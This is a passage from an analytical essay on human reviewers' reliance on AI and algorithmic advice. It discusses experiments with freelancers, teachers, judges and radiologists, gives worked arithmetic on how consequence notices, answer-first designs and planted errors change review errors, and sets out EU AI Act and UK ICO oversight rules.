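Workers whose reliance was visible overrode the AI more often and were less accurate as a result. They spent a little longer on their first answers, but those answers were not detectably better, and the workers did not choose more carefully which advice to reject. In the group with hidden reliance, 30.5 switches per 100 images raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, or about 0.78 right answers per switch. The visible group made 4.3 fewer switches per 100 images and gained 20.3 points, which is 3.5 points less, so they lost about 0.81 right answers for each switch they gave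 up. If they had mostly been rejecting bad advice, that loss would have been much smaller than the average gain per switch. Almog reached the same conclusion by simulation. When he cancelled 14% of the hidden group's switches at random, their gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the workers whose reliance was visible.

#### What workers thought the evaluator wanted

Almog describes the worker's choice with a simple rule. She switches to the AI's answer when

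her confidence in her own answer ≤ the AI's accuracy − the penalty for relying on it

To see whether workers would themselves penalise reliance on AI, he had some returning workers rate the profiles of 20 others. Part of each rater's pay depended on the next-session accuracy of one worker they had rated, usually one they had rated highly. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, and each extra point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. A worker who expected that penalty would switch to the AI's answer only when her own confidence was below 0.85 − 0.36 = 0.49. If she was 60% sure that a blurred shape was a bear, she would keep her answer, although by this rule the AI was more likely to be right.

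The penalty may be partly justified, because of two workers with the same final accuracy, the one who switched less had probably recognised more of the images alone. But workers seem to have worried about looking confident, which is separate from skill. After the task, they could choose one strength to appear in their public feedback on Upwork. Among those whose reliance on the AI was hidden, 11.9% chose "confidence in your own judgment", compared with 25.8% of those who had just been told that the feedback would also say whether they used the AI more than average.

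Almog also tried to reassure half of the workers whose reliance was visible by telling them that the specialist already knew they had good records on the platform. This made no detectable difference, and some workers said it raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

Almog changed only what the evaluator could see. The possible contract was worth the same to everyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether having more to lose makes people follow an AI more or less. In the earlier model of a disagreement, Almog's change doesn't affect the stake S but makes k more negative, because giving up one's own answer now looks bad. The crowd workers in Liel and Zalmanson's studies seemed to feel the opposite pressure, since they reported feeling uncomfortable when they disagreed with the AI.

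The order of the task may help explain the difference. The workers in Almog's study gave an answer before they saw the AI's advice, so following it meant changing their minds on the record. If they had seen the advice from the start, nobody could have told whether a worker was following it or already agreed with it. A bank that records its loan officers' first opinions could make them embarrassed to change their minds in the same way, which would discourage them from using a good system.

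#### The same effect without a job at stake

An earlier experiment with the same kind of task, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), had no career incentive. Almog recruited 220 people on Prolific and paid each a $5 bonus if their final answer was right on one image chosen at random from 50. Everyone had to join a video call of a minute or two afterwards to hear whether they had won. Half knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average.

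The call could not change anyone's pay, yet people who expected the comparison used the AI 4.5 percentage points less, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. With a $5 bonus, that loss of accuracy cost them an average of about 13 cents each. They were also 55% more likely to say they felt uncomfortable about the call. The experiment may understate the effect on people in general, because anyone who strongly disliked being watched could decline to take part.

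A short conversation with a stranger therefore reduced reliance about as much as an evaluation that could lead to more work. The two groups differed in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the similarity suggests that much of the effect on Upwork came from workers' concern about how they looked rather than from the money.

### Teachers correcting a suggested grade

Almog's workers did better the more they followed the AI, but the experts in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) should always have rejected the suggestion. In the study, 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a pupil's answers to an exercise and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had. A list marked each of the pupil's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade. It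 was 8 in the version where the suggested score was too harsh, with four answers right, and 2 in the version where it was too lenient, with only one right.

| Suggested score | Average distance from the fair grade, human label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

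When a score was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the score came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22%, based on averages adjusted for the teachers' characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the score was too lenient, the AI label made no detectable difference.

Teachers' grades contained large errors whether the suggested grade was labelled as coming from a machine or a colleague. When the suggestion was three points too harsh, teachers corrected only about half of the error on average, and they corrected less when it was three points too lenient. Anyone who ignored the suggestion and counted the right answers would have corrected all of it. Their teaching experience didn't stop the suggestion from influencing them. The experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion, so some of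 the error may reflect teachers' ordinary habits, such as reluctance to give anyone a 2.

The researchers propose that teachers let the harsh AI score stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. In their mediation analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect of the AI label. That is difficult to reconcile with their finding that teachers in both versions rated the human grader as more able than the AI. The researchers also asked about ability only after teachers had chosen a grade, so teachers may have adjusted their opinions to fit their choice.

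The AI label had a clear effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who were confident with technology, but no detectable effect among older teachers or those with only a bachelor's degree. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these differences are uncertain. Still, an organisation's most technically confident staff may not be its best reviewers.

These teachers assign grades for a living, and grades can affect a pupil's whole education. But they were answering a survey about an invented pupil, and the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity for completing it. The experiment shows that professionals can be too deferential in a familiar task, but it can't show what they would do with a pupil from their own class.

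### Child protection workers, judges and radiologists

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. A computer tool shows them a risk score for each report. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared how workers responded to correct scores and to wrong ones that the tool had displayed because of a technical fault. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

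That result is more encouraging than most of the laboratory evidence, because the workers rejected bad advice selectively. They also had information the tool lacked, since they had heard the details of the call. Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a similar decision in child protection and, according to Almog, found that workers did better with an algorithm's help. The algorithm in that study used only the family's background, and workers learned in training that the details of the call were their own contribution. Managers also encouraged teams to consult the tool in meetings, which may have made using it less embarrassing.

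Judges have generally done less well with automated advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a bail court where judges could override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges got worse results from their overrides than the algorithm would have achieved in the same cases. The figure is a share of judges, not of overrides, and a judge who did worse overall could still have improved on the algorithm in many cases.

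Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia before and after judges began receiving scores that predicted whether an offender would commit another crime. Once judges had the scores, they gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they often departed from the scores, especially by being lenient with young offenders, who tend to reoffend more. Using the scores produced no clear fall in reoffending.

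The pattern is similar in other professions. According to Almog's summary, Hoffman and colleagues (2018) found that managers who overruled a hiring algorithm often did so because of their own biases rather than useful knowledge about the applicant. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI's predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists were overconfident and failed to allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. If a radiologist and an AI both rely on the same shadow on a scan, the AI's agreement should reassure her less than an independent test would.

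None of these researchers varied the stakes. Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, came closer, though they were not studying automated advice. They had nine radiologists reread mammograms in a laboratory after reading them in their own clinics, where patients' treatment depended on the result. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic. They might have performed worse there if real consequences had simply made them anxious. But the difference may not be due to the stakes, because a clinic also has a different routine, and laboratory sets usually contain far more cancers than a day's normal screening, which may change how radiologists judge a doubtful shadow. The result is a reason for caution in applying laboratory error rates to hospitals, but it doesn't show whether the same radiologists would follow wrong advice less often in the clinic.

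### Why field results can't isolate stakes

Laboratory experiments often find that people follow advice too much, while studies of courts and clinics often find that professionals follow it too little. The two kinds of study usually count different mistakes, so this contrast doesn't by itself show that real consequences make people more independent. Experiments with a deliberately wrong adviser measure how often people accept bad advice, whereas studies of a good algorithm in a court measure how often judges reject good advice. The same judge could make both mistakes, as Johnson's participants did when they switched to right and wrong answers about equally often.

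Professionals also differ from crowd workers in ways unrelated to stakes, because they have training and often know facts that the system lacks. If hotline workers overrode the tool on 30% of reports of serious injury and 15% of reports of missed school, they might be more careful when a child could die. But callers could also give more detail about an injury, which would lead workers to override more scores even if they were equally careful with every report.

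Workload could create the reverse impression. A caseworker with 40 urgent reports may accept scores that she would question on a quiet day, so a busy department could seem to defer more because its cases are grave, even if the cause is its workload. Over three years, someone who uses a system learns its usual mistakes but may also stop looking for new ones, and a half-hour experiment is too short for participants to do either.

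Sometimes the consequences change what a reviewer thinks is the right decision. In comments at the end of their survey, several of the Greek teachers wrote that grades should take a pupil's circumstances into account, and one mentioned a girl whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. A teacher who raises that girl's grade is pursuing a goal that the score doesn't measure, rather than correcting an error in the score. The Virginia judges may likewise have thought that young people deserve leniency even when they are likely to reoffend. A researcher who measures overrides only by predicted crime would count that leniency as bad use of advice.

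Mistaken overrides are also hard to identify. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble. Researchers have to estimate this from similar defendants who were released. But those defendants may not be comparable if the judge saw something worrying in court that isn't in the records.

Another finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which Almog discusses, is the closest thing to a field test of answerability. Judges used algorithmic recommendations differently when they faced more public scrutiny. But scrutiny rose as re-election approached, so the judges also had more to lose. Albright (2024) adds evidence that a recommendation may protect a judge's reputation when a decision turns out badly. A judge near an election might follow the algorithm for that protection, or override it to look independent, and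 neither choice would show that she had become better at spotting its mistakes.

To isolate the effect of stakes in the field, researchers would need to change the consequences for the same reviewers while keeping their cases, information and workload the same. This is difficult in a court but may be more practical where reviewers make many small decisions, such as on a platform that checks image labels for both a shopping site and a medical company. The platform could randomly assign similar images to the two clients and tell reviewers truthfully where each batch was going. By hiding test images in both batches, researchers could see whether reviewers rejected more of the wrong labels and still kept the right ones when they worked for the medical company.

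## Designing human review around what reviewers believe is at stake

Reviewers who know which client will use their labels can guess how much harm a mistake might do, but many reviewers know less than that. A reviewer who checks 300 items in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, and her screen may show only a case number, a score and two buttons. She may not know whether rejecting a case cancels a store card or a mortgage, or whether a colleague will look at it again. Without this information, she can't judge how bad a mistake would be or how likely her decision is to cause harm.

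The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found a similar problem among employers that use automated recruitment tools. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager whose software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The manager may discover at the interview that a green rating was wrong, but will never meet a candidate wrongly rated red, and so has little reason to think about the mistakes that hurt candidates most.

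An organisation can try several ways of changing how reviewers respond. The last column of the table refers to the earlier model of following and overriding advice.

| Measure | What the reviewer sees | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Show who is affected | A line about what the decision does to someone | The perceived stake |
| Report outcomes | The later results of her decisions | Her estimate of who is right when she and the AI disagree |
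| Record a judgment first | The case alone, then the advice | Whether she looks at the case before accepting the advice |
| Insert known errors | Ordinary-looking cases, a few with planted mistakes | What she expects to gain by checking |
| Ease disagreement | Equally simple ways to accept and override | Discomfort and fear of blame |
| Reward correct decisions | A score from audited cases | Her personal stake |
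| Send on hard cases | Fewer cases, with more time or fuller files | Her accuracy |

### Showing who is affected

A notice can state the consequence in one sentence, such as "If you confirm, this tenant loses housing benefit from Monday." This gives reviewers more reason to open a file they would have skipped, and to object when they have noticed a mistake. The most relevant evidence is the fall in conformity among Liel and Zalmanson's crowd workers, but the images they judged were easy. The same notice might make a reviewer defer more to the automated advice on a case she can't settle.

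A general warning that the AI makes mistakes is easier to write, but it changes what the reviewer believes about the AI instead of what she thinks is at stake. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people classified images made of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. The error rate on that type was 4% among people without the AI, 35% among people with the AI but no warning, and 32% among people with both. In a second phase, the rates were 6%, 24% and 15%. The warning may have helped more in that phase, but it did little in the first, even though people without the AI found the same images easy.

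Notices can also lose their effect with repetition, as fear of the high ramp did in the virtual-reality experiment. Describing the consequence is probably safer than showing the person. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people complied more with an algorithm when it rated black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk. A photograph that reminds a reviewer that someone's future is at stake could also invite that kind of bias.

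### When a notice causes more errors than it prevents

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers follow 25% of the wrong answers and override 1% of the 9,500 right ones. With a consequence notice, they follow only 15% of the wrong answers but override 2% of the right ones. If overriding a wrong answer always corrects it, the results are as follows:

| | Without the notice | With the notice |
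|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 125 | 75 |
| Right answers overridden | 95 | 190 |
| Total errors | 220 | 265 |
| Total overrides | 470 | 615 |

The notice prevents 50 errors but causes 95 others. A manager who tracked only overrides would see them rise by almost a third and might conclude that reviewers had become more vigilant.

The notice breaks even when the extra mistaken overrides equal the errors it saves:

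9,500 × (rise in mistaken overrides) = 500 × 0.10

rise = 50 ÷ 9,500 ≈ 0.0053, or about 0.5 percentage points

Mistaken overrides can rise from 1% to about 1.5% before the notice does more harm than good. The limit is low because the AI's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by 19 to 1. If the AI got 2,000 cases wrong instead of 500, the same fall in overreliance would offset a rise of 2.5 points in mistaken overrides.

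This treats both kinds of error as equally bad. In the example, the notice is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.9 times as much harm as overriding a right one (95 ÷ 50). That could easily be true if the reviewer is looking for tumours and a mistaken override only leads to another scan. It is less likely if she is deciding whether to freeze bank accounts, since either mistake could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

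A small pilot study could detect the notice's benefit but miss its harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 25% to 15%, an organisation would need about 250 wrong answers with the notice and 250 without it. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in mistaken overrides from 1% to 1.5%, it would need about 7,700 right answers in each group, and more if a few reviewers make most of the mistakes. To find the mistaken overrides, someone would need to recheck only the cases that reviewers overrode, about 500 or 600 per 10,000.

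### Reporting outcomes back

A reviewer who learns how her past cases turned out can better judge when to trust herself. Officials who use RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, apparently don't get this feedback. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials disagree with the system 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Officials don't see the 18% figure when they use the system. That figure doesn't prove that the ratings are wrong, because it may still be well above the rate for other prisoners. But an official who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably reoffend" has seriously misunderstood the rating.

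Feedback can also increase reliance. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Repeated good advice made them rely more on the AI. When an AI is right 95% of the time, most feedback will show that it was right, so reviewers may stop looking for its mistakes. Shaw and Nave's participants became more selective when they received feedback, but they were also paid for accuracy.

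Reporting separately on disagreements might be more useful. In the example, reviewers without the notice would learn that 375 of their 470 overrides (80%) were right. With the notice, they would learn that 425 of 615 (69%) were right, and comparing the two figures would show them that most of the additional overrides were mistakes.

For many decisions, no one ever learns the outcome. A bank's loan reviewers would hear about their bad approvals but not their bad refusals, so they could become too strict. The bank could have specialists re-examine a random sample of refusals, though their opinions would be a weaker standard than actual repayments.

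### Recording a judgment before the advice appears

A reviewer who must give her own answer before seeing the system's recommendation can't approve it without looking at the case, unless she guesses. According to Agudo and colleagues, public-sector systems typically show their assessment first, and an official then confirms or modifies it without ever recording an independent judgment.

Agudo and colleagues studied whether 150 people in Spain judged criminal cases more accurately before or after seeing an AI's assessment. Each person read witness statements in three cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The supposed AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. But when the AI was right, only 35.1% of those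 who judged first got both cases right, compared with 63.2% of those who had seen its assessment.

But in the third case, the people who had judged first lost most of their advantage after they saw the AI's wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it. Of these people, 43.2% were right, compared with 34.2% of those who saw the AI's assessment from the start, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.256). Across both groups, only 25 of 150 people accepted the wrong assessment outright, but 67 chose "medium", so a count of outright acceptances would miss most of the wrong answers.

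In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, seeing the AI's wrong assessment first again pulled people's judgments towards it. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had not seen the assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among those who had.

These results suggest that organisations should ask reviewers for a judgment before showing them the AI's assessment, and keep a record of it. If a reviewer judges a defendant innocent and then changes her mind after seeing the assessment, a second person could look at the case.

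Kokje and colleagues asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. On some pairs, each person saw the AI's answer alongside the photographs. On others, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own.

| Share of all pairs | Advice alongside | Answer first, advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
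| Rejected a right AI answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Saw a wrong AI answer and accepted it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake unaided, so saw no advice | – | 1.92% |
| Total errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The second row shows that overreliance fell by more than half. But when a person and the AI made the same mistake, there was no disagreement, so the mistake stood. With those cases included, people ended up agreeing with a wrong AI answer on 2.82% of pairs when they answered first, compared with 2.12% when they saw the advice from the start. The answer-first version had slightly fewer total errors only because people rejected fewer right answers, and the difference in overall accuracy was not significant. If accepting an AI's mistake does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, the answer-first version is worse.

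Letting people decide when to see the advice didn't improve accuracy either. In another of the team's experiments, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer and did so on 27% of pairs. They asked when they were unsure, so they tended to follow the answer whether or not it was right.

An organisation also has to pay for the extra time when reviewers do the whole task themselves. Reviewers may hesitate to change an answer already on record, as Almog's freelancers seem to have done when an evaluator could see their reliance on automated advice.

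### Inserting items with known errors

Suppose a system makes one mistake in 200 cases, and the employer adds four cases with planted mistakes to every 200. A reviewer will come across five mistakes in 204 cases, so checking will seem about five times as worthwhile.

Planted mistakes also let the employer measure how many the reviewer misses. If she accepts 25 out of 100, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to identify someone who approves everything. At four planted mistakes a day, collecting 100 results would take five working weeks.

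Some indirect evidence suggests that reviewers would respond to planted mistakes. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching study by Carragher and Hancock in which people adjusted their reliance to the AI's accuracy even when nobody told them what it was. But this adjustment could also cause a problem. A reviewer who sees mistakes 2.5% of the time when the system's real error rate is 0.5% will treat it as less accurate than it is, and she may start to reject more correct answers. To detect this, the employer would also need to track her decisions on cases where it knows the AI is right.

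Planted mistakes must resemble real ones. If they are all absurd, such as a salary of £9 million on a student's loan application, reviewers will learn to look for absurdities and miss ordinary mistakes such as a wrong date. The employer also has to remove every planted case before anyone acts on it.

### Making disagreement easy and legitimate

In Agudo's experiments, as in the RisCanvi screen they imitate, people could confirm an assessment with one click, but to modify it they had to make another choice from a list. The extra click takes little effort, but some organisations require much more. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, mentions rules that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. If reviewers had to give reasons for a random sample of both approvals and overrides, they could no longer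 avoid paperwork by agreeing.

Changing the screen won't help much if reviewers expect blame for overriding. Managers could promise not to punish a reasonable override that turns out badly, and keep that promise. They could also avoid presenting the AI as more capable than the staff, since Goulas and colleagues linked teachers' deference to harsh AI scores with the ability and responsibility the teachers attributed to the AI.

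An organisation can go too far by treating overrides as a goal. Green notes that several guidance documents regard very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. But agreement is suspicious only when the system is wrong more often than reviewers disagree with it. If a manager required reviewers to override 10% of recommendations from an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers would have to make 1,000 overrides in 10,000 cases, and at least 500 of those would be mistaken even if they found every real error.

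### Rewarding correct decisions in place of agreement

Paying people for accuracy usually reduced overreliance in the experiments described earlier, but most of it remained. To pay reviewers this way, an employer first needs to know which decisions were correct. If it uses the AI's answers as the standard, or investigates every override but no approvals, it rewards reviewers for agreeing with the AI.

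A bonus based on randomly chosen cases gives reviewers little reason to check the AI's advice when it is usually right. Suppose a reviewer earns 50p for each correct decision that her employer audits. If the AI is right 95% of the time, copying it earns her an average of 47.5p per audited case, only 2.5p less than she would earn by getting every case right.

The employer could audit equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers, so that copying them all or rejecting them all would earn only 25p per case. But because wrong answers are rarer, each one would then count 19 times as much as each right one. A reviewer who cares about the bonus will then override the AI on even a modest suspicion, which can produce the many mistaken overrides in the earlier example. A fairer score would weight each type of case by how common it is and how much harm a mistake does.

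### Sending hard cases to people with more time or information

At 90 seconds each, 10,000 cases take 250 hours. In the same time, an organisation could spend nine minutes on each of 1,000 hard cases and 40 seconds on each of the others. Extra time directly improves the reviewer's accuracy, but only if the file contains enough to settle the question. Extra information can help too, as it probably did for the hotline workers in Allegheny County.

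Good sorting also makes a consequence notice less risky. Suppose 300 of the AI's 500 errors are among the 1,000 hard cases. If a notice on those cases lowers the rate at which reviewers follow wrong answers by 10 percentage points, it prevents 30 errors. The rate at which they override the 700 right answers can then rise by 4.3 points before the notice does net harm. With the same 10-point reduction among the other 9,000 cases, the limit is about 0.2 points. The notice should therefore go on the hard cases, provided their reviewers have the means to resolve them.

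Organisations can't easily tell which cases are hard. If they rely on the AI's own confidence, they will miss the cases where it is confidently wrong. Sending on only the cases where a first reviewer disagrees with the AI would miss the mistakes they both make. In Kokje's experiment, people working unaided made the same mistake as the AI on about a quarter of the cases it got wrong. Adding a few random cases to those sent on would show how many errors the sorting misses.

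Who receives these cases also matters. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues had 295 people judge whether faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that was right half the time. Among those who thought the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to choose reviewers for their enthusiasm about AI.

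### What the law asks

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. Providers must also supply the system in a way that helps reviewers stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

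These duties do not apply yet because the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, delayed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). High-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, must comply from 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside products such as machinery, toys and lifts must comply from 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

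Article 14 does not limit how much wrong advice reviewers may follow, or expressly require anyone to tell them what a decision will do to the person concerned. A reviewer could know about automation bias and still not know that her click cancels a mortgage. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law's focus on providers, because the design of a system and the context of its use also cause the bias. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but the organisation using the system decides how much time a reviewer gets.

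Under British law, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects needs special safeguards if it has no "meaningful human involvement". For involvement to count as meaningful under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person must review the decision while it can still change, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. These criteria apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. An organisation that sends only hard cases to people would therefore have to treat the rest as automated and apply the safeguards to them. The law firm Edwin Coe expects the final guidance later in 2026 (*AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*).

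### The objection that reviewers can't do the job

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight assume abilities that people don't have. He compared the requirements in 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms with the evidence on how people use algorithms. Many of the policies require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that people can override the system, understand it, and avoid relying on it too much. But people often override algorithms for the worse, explanations can make them trust wrong answers more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

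Green also thinks that ineffective oversight is harmful because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame to the person at the end of the process. After a facial recognition system in Detroit produced a false match and police arrested an innocent man, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who chose to use such a system more responsible than the people who acted on its match.

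Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Some reviewers do catch mistakes. The hotline workers followed their tool less often when its score was wrong, and in the invented example, review without the notice cuts the AI's errors from 500 to 220. Green accepts that better design may help, and considers it promising to ask reviewers for a preliminary judgment. But he doubts that design can solve the whole problem, because organisations usually adopt automated systems that outperform people and then ask those same people to catch the systems' mistakes. In Kokje's study, people who answered first and then saw any conflicting advice were right on 93.2% of pairs, only slightly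 more than the 92.5% for the AI alone.

Another reply is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. A caseworker can consider family circumstances that no score includes, and people may feel that a machine alone shouldn't decide their case. Green takes this seriously, but cites experiments in which risk scores made judges, law students and members of the public give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. If a score narrows what the reviewer considers, she may not provide the individual judgment that justified including her.

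Ordinary mistakes would also remain under his proposal. An agency could win public approval for an excellent system that still gets 1% of cases wrong, and someone would have to find those cases. So his argument is a stronger case for testing human review before relying on it than for abandoning it.

### Testing reviewers who know that it is a test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether human oversight is effective. An inspector can quickly confirm that a screen has an override button, but has to watch people work to learn whether they use it well, and watching them may change what they do.

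Reviewers may do better in a test than in real work. They know the test probably includes planted mistakes, they are rested, and they may want to impress the assessor. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of test cases but only 0.5% of real ones. Perfect checking would raise accuracy by 20 percentage points in the test and by half a point in real work, so if the stakes were the same, checking a case would be worth 40 times as much in the test.

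But staff may perform worse in a test than in real work, partly because the stakes are lower. No patient will suffer from a mistake in a test, and staff may lack the colleagues, records and telephone calls they normally use to settle a doubt. The radiologists, for example, performed better in their own clinics than in a laboratory, though stakes may not have caused the difference. Staff who expect planted AI mistakes may also reject too many correct answers, so a test can overstate both how many AI mistakes they catch and how many correct answers they wrongly override.

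An organisation can measure the gap between how reviewers behave in tests and in real work by giving them similar cases in an announced test and hidden among their ordinary cases. It should tell reviewers that hidden cases exist, but not when they will appear. The automated advice in the hidden cases needs to be wrong about as often as it is in real ones, or reviewers will notice the change. If the advice is wrong once in 200 cases, the organisation would need 20,000 cases to collect 100 mistakes, so it would have to combine results from many reviewers or accept a less realistic test with a higher error rate.
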